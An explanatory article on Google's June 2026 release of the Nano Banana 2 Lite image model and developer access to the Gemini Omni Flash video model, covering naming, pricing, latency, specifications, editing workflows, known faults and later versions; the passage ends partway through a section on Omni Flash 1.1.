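# Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite image model and the opening of Gemini Omni Flash to developers

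## What Google released on 30 June 2026

On 30 June 2026 Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite, an image model, and gave outside developers access to Gemini Omni Flash, which makes and edits short video clips with sound. Nano Banana 2 Lite makes images from a written description, with or without pictures to work from. Google announced both in *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, which also suggested using them together by making images quickly and cheaply with Nano Banana 2 Lite, then passing one to Omni Flash to animate.

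Of the two models, only Nano Banana 2 Lite was new. Google had introduced Omni Flash on 19 May at I/O, its yearly developer conference, and added it that day to the Gemini app (Google's chatbot), the video-making tool Flow, and YouTube Shorts. In *I/O 2026* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised developers the model "in the coming weeks", and they got it six weeks later.

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite and opened Gemini Omni Flash to developers on 30 June 2026. *Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Nano Banana 2 Lite support slick media* (Wheatley, 2026) covered both models that day, and Michael Gerstenhaber, a Google vice president, announced them to the company's cloud customers the same day in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market with Gemini Omni* (2026). Many articles about the release are dated July, including Business Today's *Google launches Nano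 Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026), published on 1 July.

### Some terms

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program uses to make requests to another. To get a picture from Nano Banana 2 Lite, a developer writes code that sends Google's servers a description of the picture and the model's identifier. The servers run the model and send the picture back, without anyone having to use a website.

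Google says Nano Banana 2 Lite has a latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the result, of four seconds for text-only requests. A shopper waiting for an app to show a sofa in green will notice the difference between four seconds and twenty, but the difference matters little when a program works through a list overnight and nobody is waiting.

Pichai defines tokens as "the fundamental units of data our models process". In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The models also process images and video as tokens, so a picture's size can be measured in tokens. Nano Banana 2, the larger counterpart of the Lite model, accepts up to 1 million tokens of text and images and returns images of up to 4,000 tokens, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google also bills by the token, and the per-image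 prices in its announcements are converted from token prices.

Google charges $0.034 "per 1K image" for Nano Banana 2 Lite. Here "1K" means a resolution of about 1,024 pixels on each side, so the price is for one image, not a thousand.

### Preview and general availability

Google's release notes for the Gemini API listed Nano Banana 2 Lite as generally available and Gemini Omni Flash as a public preview. Google offers generally available models for production use, in products that paying customers depend on. When it moved two of its text models to that stage in July 2026, it described them as "stable, production-ready". Any developer can use a preview model, and Google may charge for it, but the company can still change or withdraw it.

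Google can withdraw preview models quickly. It offered Nano Banana 2 and the more expensive Nano Banana Pro as previews before releasing the finished versions on 28 May 2026. Developers then had four weeks, until 25 June, to change the model identifiers in their code before requests to the old ones would fail. On 27 August, Google released Omni Flash 1.1, a generally available successor to the Omni Flash preview, and set 30 September as the date for deprecating the preview.

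Nano Banana 2 Lite seems to have skipped the preview stage. Nano Banana Pro spent six months in preview and Nano Banana 2 spent three, but the release notes list no preview of the Lite model. A company could therefore build a product on it from the first day, while anyone who built on Omni Flash in June had to expect to revise their work.

Google Cloud's terms for large customers differed in the same way. Gerstenhaber offered provisioned throughput for Nano Banana 2 Lite immediately and said it would follow "soon" for Omni Flash. Provisioned throughput is capacity that a customer reserves so that heavy traffic does not slow its requests.

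### The Nano Banana family and its names

According to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, another DeepLearning.AI article, "Nano Banana" began as a placeholder codename for an image model that Google officially launched in August 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google has kept both the nickname and the Gemini name for every model since.

The formal name, "Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image", is more informative than "Nano Banana 2 Lite". The number is the generation of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, on which the image model runs. "Flash-Lite" is the size. Google sells Gemini in a large Pro version, a faster and cheaper Flash version, and an even cheaper Flash-Lite version. "Image" means that the model produces images. In their code, developers use the identifier gemini-3.1-flash-lite-image.

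The nicknames are easier to remember than the identifiers, but they are a worse guide to the order of the models. Nano Banana 2 came out after Nano Banana Pro and runs on a later generation of Gemini, but it is less powerful for difficult jobs. By October 2026 Google had begun to include the nickname in the identifier, with an update to Nano Banana 2 that developers access as gemini-nano-banana-2.1.

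On the day of the Lite release the family had four members. The last column gives the role that Google assigned to each.

| Nickname | Formal name | Launch | Role in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | Legacy model; Google recommends moving to Nano Banana 2 Lite |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 | Complex professional work in which accuracy matters more than speed |
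| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | General use, with a balance of quality, speed and cost |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 30 June 2026 | Large volumes of images, close to real time |

The first Nano Banana became popular mainly for editing images. Thompson (2025) recounted for Google, in *13 of the best Nano Banana trends from 2025*, that people liked how it kept a face or an object consistent between edits and could blend several photographs into one. Pet figurines were among the trends it started. Nano Banana Pro added more reasoning before generating an image, legible text in several languages, and the use of current information from Google Search, according to Android Authority's launch article, *Nano Banana Pro is here, making Google’s image model better than ever* (2025).

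Nano Banana 2 brought much of this to a faster and cheaper model. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, announced that the model could keep up to five characters and 14 objects recognisable within one piece of work, and could produce images from 512 pixels up to 4K, roughly four times the width of a 1K image. Google made it the standard image model in the Gemini app in place of Pro, which paying subscribers could still choose for specialised tasks.

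The Lite model entered at the bottom of an existing range. Google aimed it at developers who still used the original Nano Banana, and said that switching to the new model's identifier would give them better images at lower cost and with less waiting. It did not suggest that anyone replace Nano Banana Pro. *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that the site's journalists still mostly used Pro because they found that it produced better images and followed prompts more reliably than Nano Banana 2.

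Google was retiring older models at the same time. On 15 June it had told developers that it would shut down Imagen 4, from an earlier and separate line of image models, on 17 August. It had also scheduled versions 2 and 3 of Veo, its established video model, to close in the Gemini API on 30 June, the day Omni Flash opened. Google directed Veo users to Veo 3.1 rather than Omni Flash, as one would expect while Omni Flash was only a preview.

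Pichai presented Omni Flash as the first member of Gemini Omni, a family of models that Google eventually wants to produce any kind of output from any kind of input. Video output came first, with images and text to follow.

### Where each model is available

Developers can use both models through Google AI Studio, the Gemini API or the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google AI Studio is a website where developers can try a model by hand and get access to the API, which is the programming interface. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is the Google Cloud service through which businesses use the models.

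The consumer products differ more. The table combines Google's list with the YouTube access Pichai announced in May. A dash means Google named no access in either source.

| Product | What it is | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Google Flow | Tool for making video | Yes | Yes |
| AI Mode in Search | Conversational form of Google Search | Yes | – |
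| NotebookLM | Assistant for working with one's own documents | Yes | – |
| Google Photos | Photo storage and editing | Yes | – |
| Stitch | Tool for designing app and web pages | Yes | – |
| Google Ads | Google's advertising service | Yes | – |
| YouTube Shorts | Short videos on YouTube | – | Yes |

Developers could use Nano Banana 2 Lite immediately. Google described the model as "rolling out" or "coming" to its consumer products, so some people presumably waited longer.

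### Why developer access matters

Before 30 June, everyone except a few companies with early access, such as the advertising group WPP, had to make Omni Flash clips by hand in one of Google's apps, typing each request and saving each result. This was impractical for a shop that wanted clips of 8,000 products. With the API, the shop can write a program that automatically sends each product photograph in its catalogue to the model and stores the resulting clip.

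The program can also make media while a customer is using it. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* says the release matters because generation, once a slow production step done beforehand, is now cheap and fast enough to run inside an app at the moment of use. For example, Tao Zhang, co-founder of the software agent company Manus AI, told Google that Manus had been testing Nano Banana 2 Lite inside its agents, which build slide decks and web pages on their own and need pictures as they go. Google chose this testimonial for its own launch post, so it is better evidence of what the model is for than of how well it works.

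The argument is stronger for images than for video. An app can generate media on demand only if users will wait for it, and Google published a latency for Nano Banana 2 Lite but not for Omni Flash. Programmable media was not new either, since developers had for months been able to request images from earlier Nano Banana models and video from Veo. Omni Flash gave them a video model that lets a program request changes in plain language to a clip it has just received.

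Pichai said more than 8.5 million developers build with Google's models each month.

### How many images people make

Google's latest figure for the whole Nano Banana family is more than 50 billion images, which Pichai gave in a speech on 19 May 2026. Inquisitr's *Google rolls out Nano Banana 3 image model with object-level editing* (2026) still attributed that figure to Google in December, in a report on the family's next model. Alessio and Segaran (2026) had announced that model the same day in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, a paper by Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), dates the figure to May. The total therefore includes no images from Nano Banana 2 Lite, which came out six weeks later, and the true number by December must have been higher.

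Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that users created more than 200 million images in the first week after Nano Banana's August 2025 launch, and that the Gemini app gained 10 million new users. By 12 September, Google (2025) counted over 500 million images. The total reached 5 billion before the model was two months old, according to Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months*. It rose to 50 billion by the following May, about seven months later. That is an average of about 200 million images a day, close to the total for the first week.

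These are all Google's own counts, and the company has not explained how it makes them or what share comes from developers' programs. A little more is known about what people ask for in the Gemini app. Tucker-Ray and colleagues sorted 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 into groups of similar requests, using software that kept individual prompts and pictures hidden from the researchers. This produced 375 groups of social and viral images, 191 of branding and marketing, 135 of product pictures for online shops, 66 of architecture and interiors, and 64 of educational and technical material. These numbers do not measure shares of use, because the groups vary in size and the researchers kept only the recreational ones that matched known social-media trends. They do show that people make a wide range of commercial requests in the chatbot, one picture at a time, and a cheap model behind an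 API can take over that kind of work in bulk.

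## How Nano Banana 2 Lite makes and edits an image

Suppose a furniture shop wants a picture of its lamp beside its armchair in a sunlit living room. The shop's program sends Nano Banana 2 Lite photographs of the two products and a sentence describing the scene. A few seconds later, it receives a 1K picture, perhaps with a little text.

### From prompt to picture

A request can contain text and up to 14 images. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, gives sample code for the Interactions API, the part of the Gemini API that stores a session so that later requests can refer to earlier ones. The code lists the text and images as separate items and encodes each image file as a string of characters. A request can also specify the shape of the new image, such as square or widescreen. Otherwise the model matches the shape of the input image, or makes a square if there is no input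 image.

The model processes each input image as 1,120 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite)*. Fourteen images come to 15,680 tokens, about a quarter of Google Cloud's 65,536-token input limit.

Google calls these pictures reference images because they show the model something to reproduce. According to the guide, the Lite model accepts up to 14 images of objects, such as the lamp and the armchair, but has no allotment for characters or styles. Developers can still send a photograph of a person. For example, one of Google's demonstration apps uses the Lite model to place a user's selfie at famous landmarks.

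Before it returns a picture, the model works through the prompt in a process Google calls thinking. Google says its Gemini 3 image models make up to two interim images to test the composition, the last of which is the finished picture. Developers can view the interim images and read a summary of the reasoning. They can also choose between two thinking levels, minimal and high, according to the model's developer documentation page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite image*. Minimal is the default for Nano Banana 2 and probably for the Lite model too.

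When Google had people compare pictures made with and without thinking, they preferred the thinking version for general edits but saw almost no difference in ordinary pictures made from text. According to the guide, developers cannot switch thinking off, so "without" presumably means the minimal level.

### What Google has disclosed about the model

Most of what Google has published about how it built the model is in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card in which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, briefly describes the model, its test results and its limits. Google DeepMind says it based the image model on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and trained it on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips Google designed for this kind of computation.

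Google designed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for high-volume work such as translation and classification. It accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text, so Google must have added the ability to produce pictures for Nano Banana 2 Lite. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), Flash-Lite is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model. For the architecture and training data, each model card refers readers to the card of the model it is based on.

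"Based on" could mean, for example, that Google trained an existing model further, or that it trained a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). An online note titled *Nano Banana 2 Lite* calls the model a distilled version of Nano Banana 2, but the model card does not support this.

The model is a transformer trained on text and images, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*. A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens and calculates how strongly each token should influence the others. According to the same article, Google has withheld the details of the training data and the number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training. The model card lists some training methods among its safety measures, including data filtering and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the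 outputs guide further training.

Google has not explained how the model produces pixels either. Image generators in general use two main methods, sometimes in combination:

- A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains.
- An autoregressive model produces image tokens one after another, each depending on those before it, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

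Google counts a 1K picture from the Lite model as 1,120 output tokens. This does not establish that the model uses the autoregressive method, because Google also uses tokens as a billing unit. Token counts also do not closely follow pixel counts. A 2K picture from Nano Banana 2 has four times as many pixels as a 1K picture, but Google counts both as 1,120 tokens.

### Editing over several turns

Suppose the shop likes its picture but wants a blue wall. Google's first response included an identifier for that interaction. The program sends a new instruction, "Make the wall blue and keep everything else the same", and puts the identifier in a field called previous_interaction_id. Google's servers retrieve the stored session, so the program does not have to send the picture again. The model returns a new picture, which the shop can refer to in a third request.

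Google's guide demonstrates this with Nano Banana 2. The first prompt is for an infographic that explains photosynthesis as a recipe, and the second is for the same infographic in Spanish with nothing else changed.

The wording of the instruction is the only safeguard for the rest of the picture, so a request to change the wall might also move the lamp slightly or alter the chair's fabric. Google advises developers to describe an important face or logo in detail and to state that it must stay the same.

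Google's documentation is inconsistent about how well the Lite model handles a series of edits. The guide recommends refining images through conversation, but describes the Lite model as "not optimized" for multi-turn sequential editing. The developer page lists "fast multi-turn local edits" as a key capability, such as colour swaps, stickers and background adjustments. Both can be true if the model handles a few small changes well but not a long series. Each edit starts from the previous result, so a face that changes slightly each time may be hard to recognise after several edits.

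The online note *Nano Banana 2 Lite* reports the opposite impression from one early user, who found the Lite model better at repeated edits than the full one, which tended to stay too close to earlier versions of a picture. This is a single comment, so Google's own description is a safer basis for designing a product.

### What the Lite model lacks beside Nano Banana 2

The table draws on Google's developer guide, the two model cards and Google Cloud's specifications. For the larger model, the card is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), and the token limits come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*.

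| | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Image sizes | 1K | 512 pixels, 1K, 2K and 4K |
| Google Search | No | Yes, for web pages and images |
| Reference images | Up to 14 objects | Up to 10 objects and 4 characters |
| Maximum input | 65,536 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Maximum output | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

The size limit matters most for print and large screens. A widescreen 1K picture from Nano Banana 2 measures 1,376 by 768 pixels, which is smaller than a Full HD screen. If the Lite model uses the same dimensions, its pictures will suit a phone or a product listing but look soft on a poster.

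Nano Banana 2 Lite lacks grounding, Google's term for looking up information with Google Search and using it in the picture. This limits what the model can depict accurately. In one of the guide's examples, Nano Banana 2 charts San Francisco's weather for the next five days. The Lite model cannot look up the forecast, and its knowledge ends in January 2025, so a developer would have to put the temperatures in the prompt. Nano Banana 2 can also search for photographs of an unfamiliar subject, such as a rare butterfly, before generating an image of it. With the Lite model, the developer has to find a photograph and send it as a reference.

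### How fast the model is

Google's launch announcement gives a figure of four seconds, but the developer page lists "sub-2 second end-to-end latency". The developer page also says the model is "targeting" less than two seconds, so the lower number may be a design goal that Google left in its documentation. Gerstenhaber is more cautious in the announcement to cloud customers, writing that the model takes "as little as four seconds", which makes four seconds the best case. Editing may take slightly longer than generating a new picture.

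For its own latency chart, Google DeepMind used data from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Other outside timings fit the four-second figure better than the two-second one. The most explicit is in Puter's *Nano Banana 2 Lite Review*, from a platform that offers the model to developers. Puter sent one prompt to four Nano Banana models, three times each, and measured the full wait in a web browser, including network delays and queues. The prompt asked for a page from a children's book with the same fox in three poses and a hand-lettered title. The average times were:

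| Model | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 3.23 seconds |
| Nano Banana 2 | 7.73 seconds |
| Nano Banana | 11.13 seconds |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.02 seconds |

Puter's test was small, with three runs of one prompt, and it cannot show how the model performs at busy times. Its code also requested Nano Banana 2 and Pro by their preview identifiers, so it may not have timed the finished versions. The Lite model's lead is large enough that it is probably the fastest of the models tested, even if the exact ratios are wrong.

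*Nano Banana 2 Lite*, a help page from Artlist, which hosts the model, puts the latency at around five seconds. An online note, also titled *Nano Banana 2 Lite*, draws on early testing by Max Woolf and gives two to five seconds. A developer designing an app should therefore plan for about four seconds and allow for more.

It is harder to say how much faster the Lite model is than Nano Banana 2, because published times for the larger model vary so much. Puter's averages make the Lite model 2.4 times as fast. Max Child, whose company Weekend makes a voice-controlled television game, told Google DeepMind that it was about 2.7 times faster. But *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* gave four to six seconds for Nano Banana 2, which would leave little difference between the models. The note that draws on Woolf's testing gives about 30 seconds. Some of this variation may come from settings, since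 Nano Banana 2 can make larger pictures and think for longer.

Google says developers use the thinking level to balance quality against latency, but it has not published a time for the Lite model at the high level. The four-second figure therefore probably describes minimal thinking, and a developer who wants the high level in a live app will have to measure how long it takes.

### How speed changes prompting

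TechRadar's *I tried Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google's new 4-second AI image generator* describes how the shorter wait changed the way the reviewer wrote prompts. Slower generators can take up to a minute, so the reviewer had learned to work out a careful prompt before sending it. With the Lite model, the reviewer instead tried rough ideas and then discarded or revised them.

In one trial, the reviewer began with the prompt "a busy farmer's market". Crowds are difficult for image generators because they involve so many people, poses and interactions. The first picture was only fine, so the reviewer added details one by one, including children chasing bubbles, an elderly couple buying flowers and a street musician, and had about a dozen versions in a few minutes. At four seconds each, the model would have needed less than a minute to make them all. The reviewer spent most of the time looking and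 typing, so a faster model would have saved very little.

The reviewer also asked for a six-panel comic about a businessman who accidentally swaps briefcases with an alien. The characters stayed consistent and the story made sense, but the man's briefcase vanished in panel two, and in panel three he was carrying two. The reviewer fixed this with a few more prompts. Nano Banana 2, tried for comparison, did not make the same mistake.

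TechRadar concludes that trying again is easier than perfecting the prompt, and that a user might develop a prompt in the Lite model and then run it in Nano Banana 2 for the final picture. That works when somebody looks at every result. A program that makes thousands of pictures overnight won't detect a missing briefcase unless its developer adds a check, so the reviewer's experience applies more to sketching than to mass production.

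The reviewer also had both models draw a fleet of steampunk airships above the Earth. More than one person who saw the two pictures without labels guessed wrong or thought the same model had made both. This was an informal test of one pair of pictures, but the result fits Google's own ratings, in which the Lite model comes much closer to Nano Banana 2 at making new pictures than at most kinds of editing.

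### Where Google's specifications disagree

Latency is not the only specification on which Google's pages differ.

| Specification | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum input | 1 million tokens (model card) | 65,536 tokens (developer page and Google Cloud) |
| Maximum output | 4,000 tokens for images and 64,000 for text (model card) | 4,096 tokens (developer page and Google Cloud) |
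| Picture shapes | 10 (developer guide) | 14 (Google Cloud) |
| Video as input | No (developer page and guide) | Yes (Google Cloud) |

The largest difference is in maximum input, which is given as either a million tokens, enough for several long books, or 65,536, enough for part of one. The model card for Nano Banana 2 also lists a million, although Google Cloud's limit for that model is 131,072. The larger number is probably what the underlying Gemini models can process, and the smaller ones what Google accepts through its services, so 65,536 is the safer limit for developers to design for.

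Google Cloud's page also gives two conflicting output limits. One is a maximum output of 4,096 tokens, enough for three images at 1,120 tokens each. The other allows 32,768 tokens of images per prompt, enough for 29. The developer page advertises 14 aspect ratios but lists only 10, omitting the four long, narrow ones that Google Cloud's page includes, such as 1:8 and 8:1.

The disagreement about video may reflect a real difference between the two services. Google Cloud says the model samples video at one frame per second, using 70 tokens per frame, but Google's guide to the Gemini API says only Nano Banana 2 accepts video. A developer who needs video input should test it on the service they intend to use.

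### Known faults

Google lists several faults in the model card:

- Small text often comes out blurred, and long paragraphs or full pages of text come out badly.
- A person in the result does not always look like the person in the input picture.
- The model sometimes confuses left and right.
- In an edit, it occasionally copies the user's picture into the result, so the requested change may be missing.
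- When a user draws on a picture to mark a change, the model may carry out only part of the instruction or leave the drawn lines in the result.
- Its 3D reasoning, knowledge of the world and factual accuracy are limited.

The problem with text is partly due to the image's size. A page of 50 lines in an image 1,024 pixels high leaves about 20 pixels for each line, including the gaps. A short title has much more room, and Puter found that the title on its children's book page was legible. Nano Banana 2 can produce 2K or 4K images when the text is small, but the Lite model has no larger size. Google suggests settling the wording first and then asking for an image that contains it, which should reduce spelling mistakes but won't increase the resolution.

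For the furniture shop, the model might confuse left and right and put the lamp on the wrong side of the chair, or its weak 3D reasoning might lead it to draw the chair from an angle at which the legs do not line up. Google DeepMind warns that the model can also struggle with small faces, large changes in lighting such as day to night, and blending several images. It tells users to check infographics and other pictures of data because the model may get the facts wrong.

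The card for Nano Banana 2 lists the same faults in the same words, so these lists do not show how much worse the Lite model is. But eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images* cites a report by the technology site Ars Technica that the Lite model has more trouble with small text, makes more mistakes in infographics and draws the same character less consistently across images. In Google's own ratings, the Lite model falls furthest behind Nano Banana 2 when it edits text within a picture.

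### Nano Banana 2.1 and Nano Banana 3

Google released Nano Banana 2.1, an update to Nano Banana 2, on 7 October 2026. *谷歌 AI 图像模型 Nano Banana 2.1 发布* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says the update mainly improved visual design, the consistency of a subject's appearance, and masked editing, where a user selects part of a picture and changes only that part. A later version of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* also lists better text and more consistency over several turns. It calls Nano Banana 2 the previous generation and recommends 2.1 for all new projects.

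On 16 November Google began moving Google Pics, its app for making and editing images, to Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that the model was less likely to make edits the user had not asked for.

Nano Banana 3 followed on 8 December, and Alessio and Segaran introduced it as Google's most precise image model. In *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing*, Keverenge (2026) explains that a user can select an object with a tap, a rough drawing or a description, and the model finds the object's edges. Google says the user can then change that object without altering anything else, such as by rewriting a poster's headline while keeping the layout.

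The model can also split a flat picture into layers for the background, objects and text, and fill in the areas the objects had hidden. The furniture shop could use this to move its lamp to the other side of the chair without asking for a new picture of the room. Nano Banana 3 can also make pictures with transparent backgrounds, match exact colours and apply specific fonts. It can produce layered vector graphics through the Gemini API and Google Flow, and the user can rewrite the text in these graphics without running the model again.

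Nano Banana 3 generates images at 1K or 2K and can then enlarge them to 4K or 8K, whereas its predecessor, Nano Banana 2.1, generates them at up to 4K. Google offers Nano Banana 3 to developers through the Gemini API and to adult users of the Gemini app, with usage limits that depend on their subscription.

Neither release appears to have displaced Nano Banana 2 Lite. After 2.1 came out, Google still listed Lite in its guide as its fastest and cheapest image model and recommended it to developers leaving the original Nano Banana. The entries from 27 October to 3 December 2026 in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices to developers, show no plan to retire it.

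## How Gemini Omni Flash makes and edits a video

Users of Gemini Omni Flash can describe a clip in words, supply pictures for it or upload an existing video, then ask for changes in plain language. When Google opened the model to developers in June 2026, clips were limited to ten seconds and several features were missing. Google added most of those features in version 1.1 in August and version 1.2 in November.

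### What Google has disclosed about the model

Like Nano Banana 2 Lite, Omni Flash is a transformer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), it takes text, images, audio and video and returns video with audio. Because one network processes everything together, a prompt can refer to things in other inputs, such as "the woman in the photograph", and the sound can match the action, such as a clap when two hands meet.

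Google trained the model on the same four kinds of material. The audio and video came with text captions at different levels of detail, so the model could learn how descriptions match footage. One caption might mention only a dog running on a beach, while another also describes the light and the camera movement. That variety probably helps the model follow both short and long prompts. Google also used synthetic captions, written by software, to cover more concepts. It filtered the training videos for quality, safety and legal compliance, and removed clips with nearly the same content as others.

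The card omits the source of the training videos, the parameter count, and how the transformer's output becomes video. Google DeepMind writes that Omni Flash combines Gemini's intelligence with "our generative media models", which could mean that a diffusion model produces the frames, but the card does not confirm this.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, the specification for the June version, limits output to 57,920 tokens. If that corresponds to a full ten-second clip, each second would take 5,792 tokens, about as many as five pictures from Nano Banana 2 Lite. A second of video contains 24 frames, so the model would use far fewer tokens per frame than the image model uses per picture.

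### Which inputs developers could use

Developers got a narrower version of the model than the card describes. Google invited users of its apps to combine images, audio, video and text in its May announcement, *Introducing Gemini Omni*. But even in the apps, voice recordings were the only audio that worked as references at launch, with other kinds of sound to follow, according to PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video by just talking to it* (2026).

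The June API accepted text, up to ten images and up to three videos in one prompt, but no audio files. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* still listed audio as unsupported. For version 1.2, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list text, images and video as the inputs. A developer can therefore ask for a techno beat in words, but cannot send a song for the clip to follow or a recording of the voice a character should have.

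### Text to video

The simplest request contains the model's identifier and a description of the video. One example in Google's guide to Omni Flash describes a marble rolling fast along a chain-reaction track in one smooth shot. The response is a list of steps: the user's input, a "thought" step containing text, and the finished MP4 file. The thought step suggests that the model reasons about the prompt before making the video, as the Nano Banana models do.

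A small video arrives inside the response as a long string of characters. For videos over 4 megabytes, Google recommends requesting a link instead. The developer's program then checks the link every few seconds until the file is ready to download.

Developers can choose between widescreen and upright video but control most other things through the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention shots, the model usually makes a clip with several of them and tries to build a small story. A furniture shop that only wants the camera to move slowly around a chair can avoid this by asking for "a single continuous shot" with no scene cuts.

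The model also adds a soundtrack unless the prompt rules it out. Google advises developers to describe any music they want and to write "No dialogue" or "No extra sound effects" to leave those out. These instructions go in the ordinary prompt because Omni Flash has no negative prompt, a separate field in some video models for listing what to exclude.

A prompt can also set the timing. A developer can write that a woman enters after three seconds, or divide the clip into intervals in which a person walks from 0 to 3 seconds, turns around from 3 to 6 and runs from 6 to 10. The words on any visible sign or shopfront are also worth specifying, even in the background. Google says the model fully supports English, but the company has not evaluated prompts in other languages.

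### Image to video, and video from reference images

An image can serve as the first frame of a video or as a reference. If a furniture shop sends a photograph of an armchair as the first frame, the clip opens on that exact picture and then starts to move. If the shop sends it as a reference image, the model puts the same armchair into a new scene, which might never show the chair from the angle in the photograph.

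By default, the model infers the role from the prompt. In one of Google's examples, the input is a drawing of a fish jumping out of water, and the prompt is for realistic footage that uses the drawing "only as a guide for movement" and never shows it. Without that instruction, the clip might begin with the drawing. Google recommends describing the movement in detail, because a vague prompt such as "make it move" gives duller results.

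To make a video from reference images, the program sends one picture for each subject. The guide's example uses a picture of a cat and a picture of yarn, with a prompt for a cat batting at a ball of yarn. A reference can also supply a style, so one image could show what a woman looks like and another the style in which to paint her.

This gets harder to follow as the number of images grows, so Google defines tags that a developer can write into the prompt to mark each image as the first frame, the last frame or a numbered reference. A longer example in the guide uses six references to build a ten-second fashion sequence in which three people appear in turn, each holding a different object. The tags specify which object belongs to which person.

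If the prompt still doesn't work, the developer can name the mode, such as image to video or reference to video, in a field called "task". Google suggests this only as a fallback, because setting the field adds constraints.

### Editing a clip by conversation

Omni Flash can change a clip it has already made. This works through the Interactions API, which Google launched in December 2025 and which also handles repeated edits with the image models. The guide's example goes like this:

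1. The program asks for a video of a woman playing the violin outdoors. Google's servers store the clip and return it with an identifier for the interaction.
2. The program sends the instruction "Make the violin invisible" and puts the identifier in the previous_interaction_id field.
3. The servers retrieve the stored clip, and the model makes a new one in which the woman plays without a visible violin. This response has its own identifier, so the next instruction can refer to the new clip.

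Since each result has its own identifier, a program could presumably also return to an earlier clip and try a different change.

Editing this way depends on the stored clip. A developer can get faster responses by changing several settings, one of which stops Google from storing the interaction, but later instructions then can't refer to the clip by its identifier. An app whose users will want changes should leave storage on.

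Google recommends adding "Keep everything else the same" to an instruction that concerns one part of the video. In the violin example, "everything else" means the woman, her clothes and the background. The model makes a whole new video at every turn, so, as with pictures, this wording is the only protection for the parts that should stay the same.

Short instructions work best for edits, and Google warns that overly descriptive ones can cause unintended changes. In its example, which starts with a man sitting on a sofa, the recommended prompt asks for a cat to jump onto his lap and for him to pet it. The prompt leaves out the cat's size and color, the side of the screen it comes from, and the way the man looks down as he strokes it. Google advises giving more detail for a new clip, but in an edit the stored video already supplies most of the detail.

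Google Cloud suggests using these edits to swap characters or products, change the visual style, add objects and relight scenes. Developers can also upload camera footage. In one example, a person touches a mirror, and the prompt is to make the glass ripple like liquid and turn the person's arm into the same reflective material. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* describes combining such footage with a picture of a character, who then performs the person's movements and dialogue.

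Uploaded videos could last at most ten seconds in version 1.1, and Google does not offer the feature to users in some European countries. The API does not allow voice editing, although the model can change what people say.

### The limits of the June preview

In its launch post, Google listed several limits. New clips lasted up to ten seconds, and the API produced them only at 720p (usually 1,280 by 720 pixels). Users could make up to three edits in a row. The API could not extend a clip and did not accept audio references.

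The API accepted video clips of up to three seconds as references, but the model did not process them correctly. For example, a program could send a clip of a dancer's routine for a cartoon bear to copy and get back a video of the bear moving differently, with no error message. A developer who had not read the list of limitations might have spent hours rewriting the prompt.

Google also acknowledged problems keeping characters consistent when the scene changed or the camera panned. This is a serious fault for storytelling, since viewers notice at once if a character's face changes after a cut.

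Veo already had some of these features. According to Google's changelog, from October 2025 Veo 3.1 could extend its own clips and generate a video between a first and a last frame, and Google added 4K output in January 2026. So in June, developers had to choose between Omni Flash's conversational editing and Veo's longer list of controls.

The table shows how the main limits changed.

| | June preview | Version 1.1 (27 August) | Version 1.2 (5 November) |
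|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a new clip | 3–10 seconds | 3–10 seconds | 3–15 seconds |
| Maximum length after extension | No extension | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p | 360p or 720p, with upscaling to 1080p and 4K | 360p or 720p, with upscaling to 1080p and 4K |
| First and last frames together | No | Yes | Yes, for clips of 3–10 seconds |
| Audio references | No | No | No |

Google may have removed the three-edit limit in version 1.1. Its August guide gives no maximum number of edits, but Google did not announce such a change.

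### Version 1.1

The largest addition in August was extension, which continues a clip from where it stops. A developer refers to the earlier clip, writes something like "Continue the scene", and can also describe what happens next. Each extension adds three to ten seconds. A ten-second clip with three full extensions reaches the 40-second limit.

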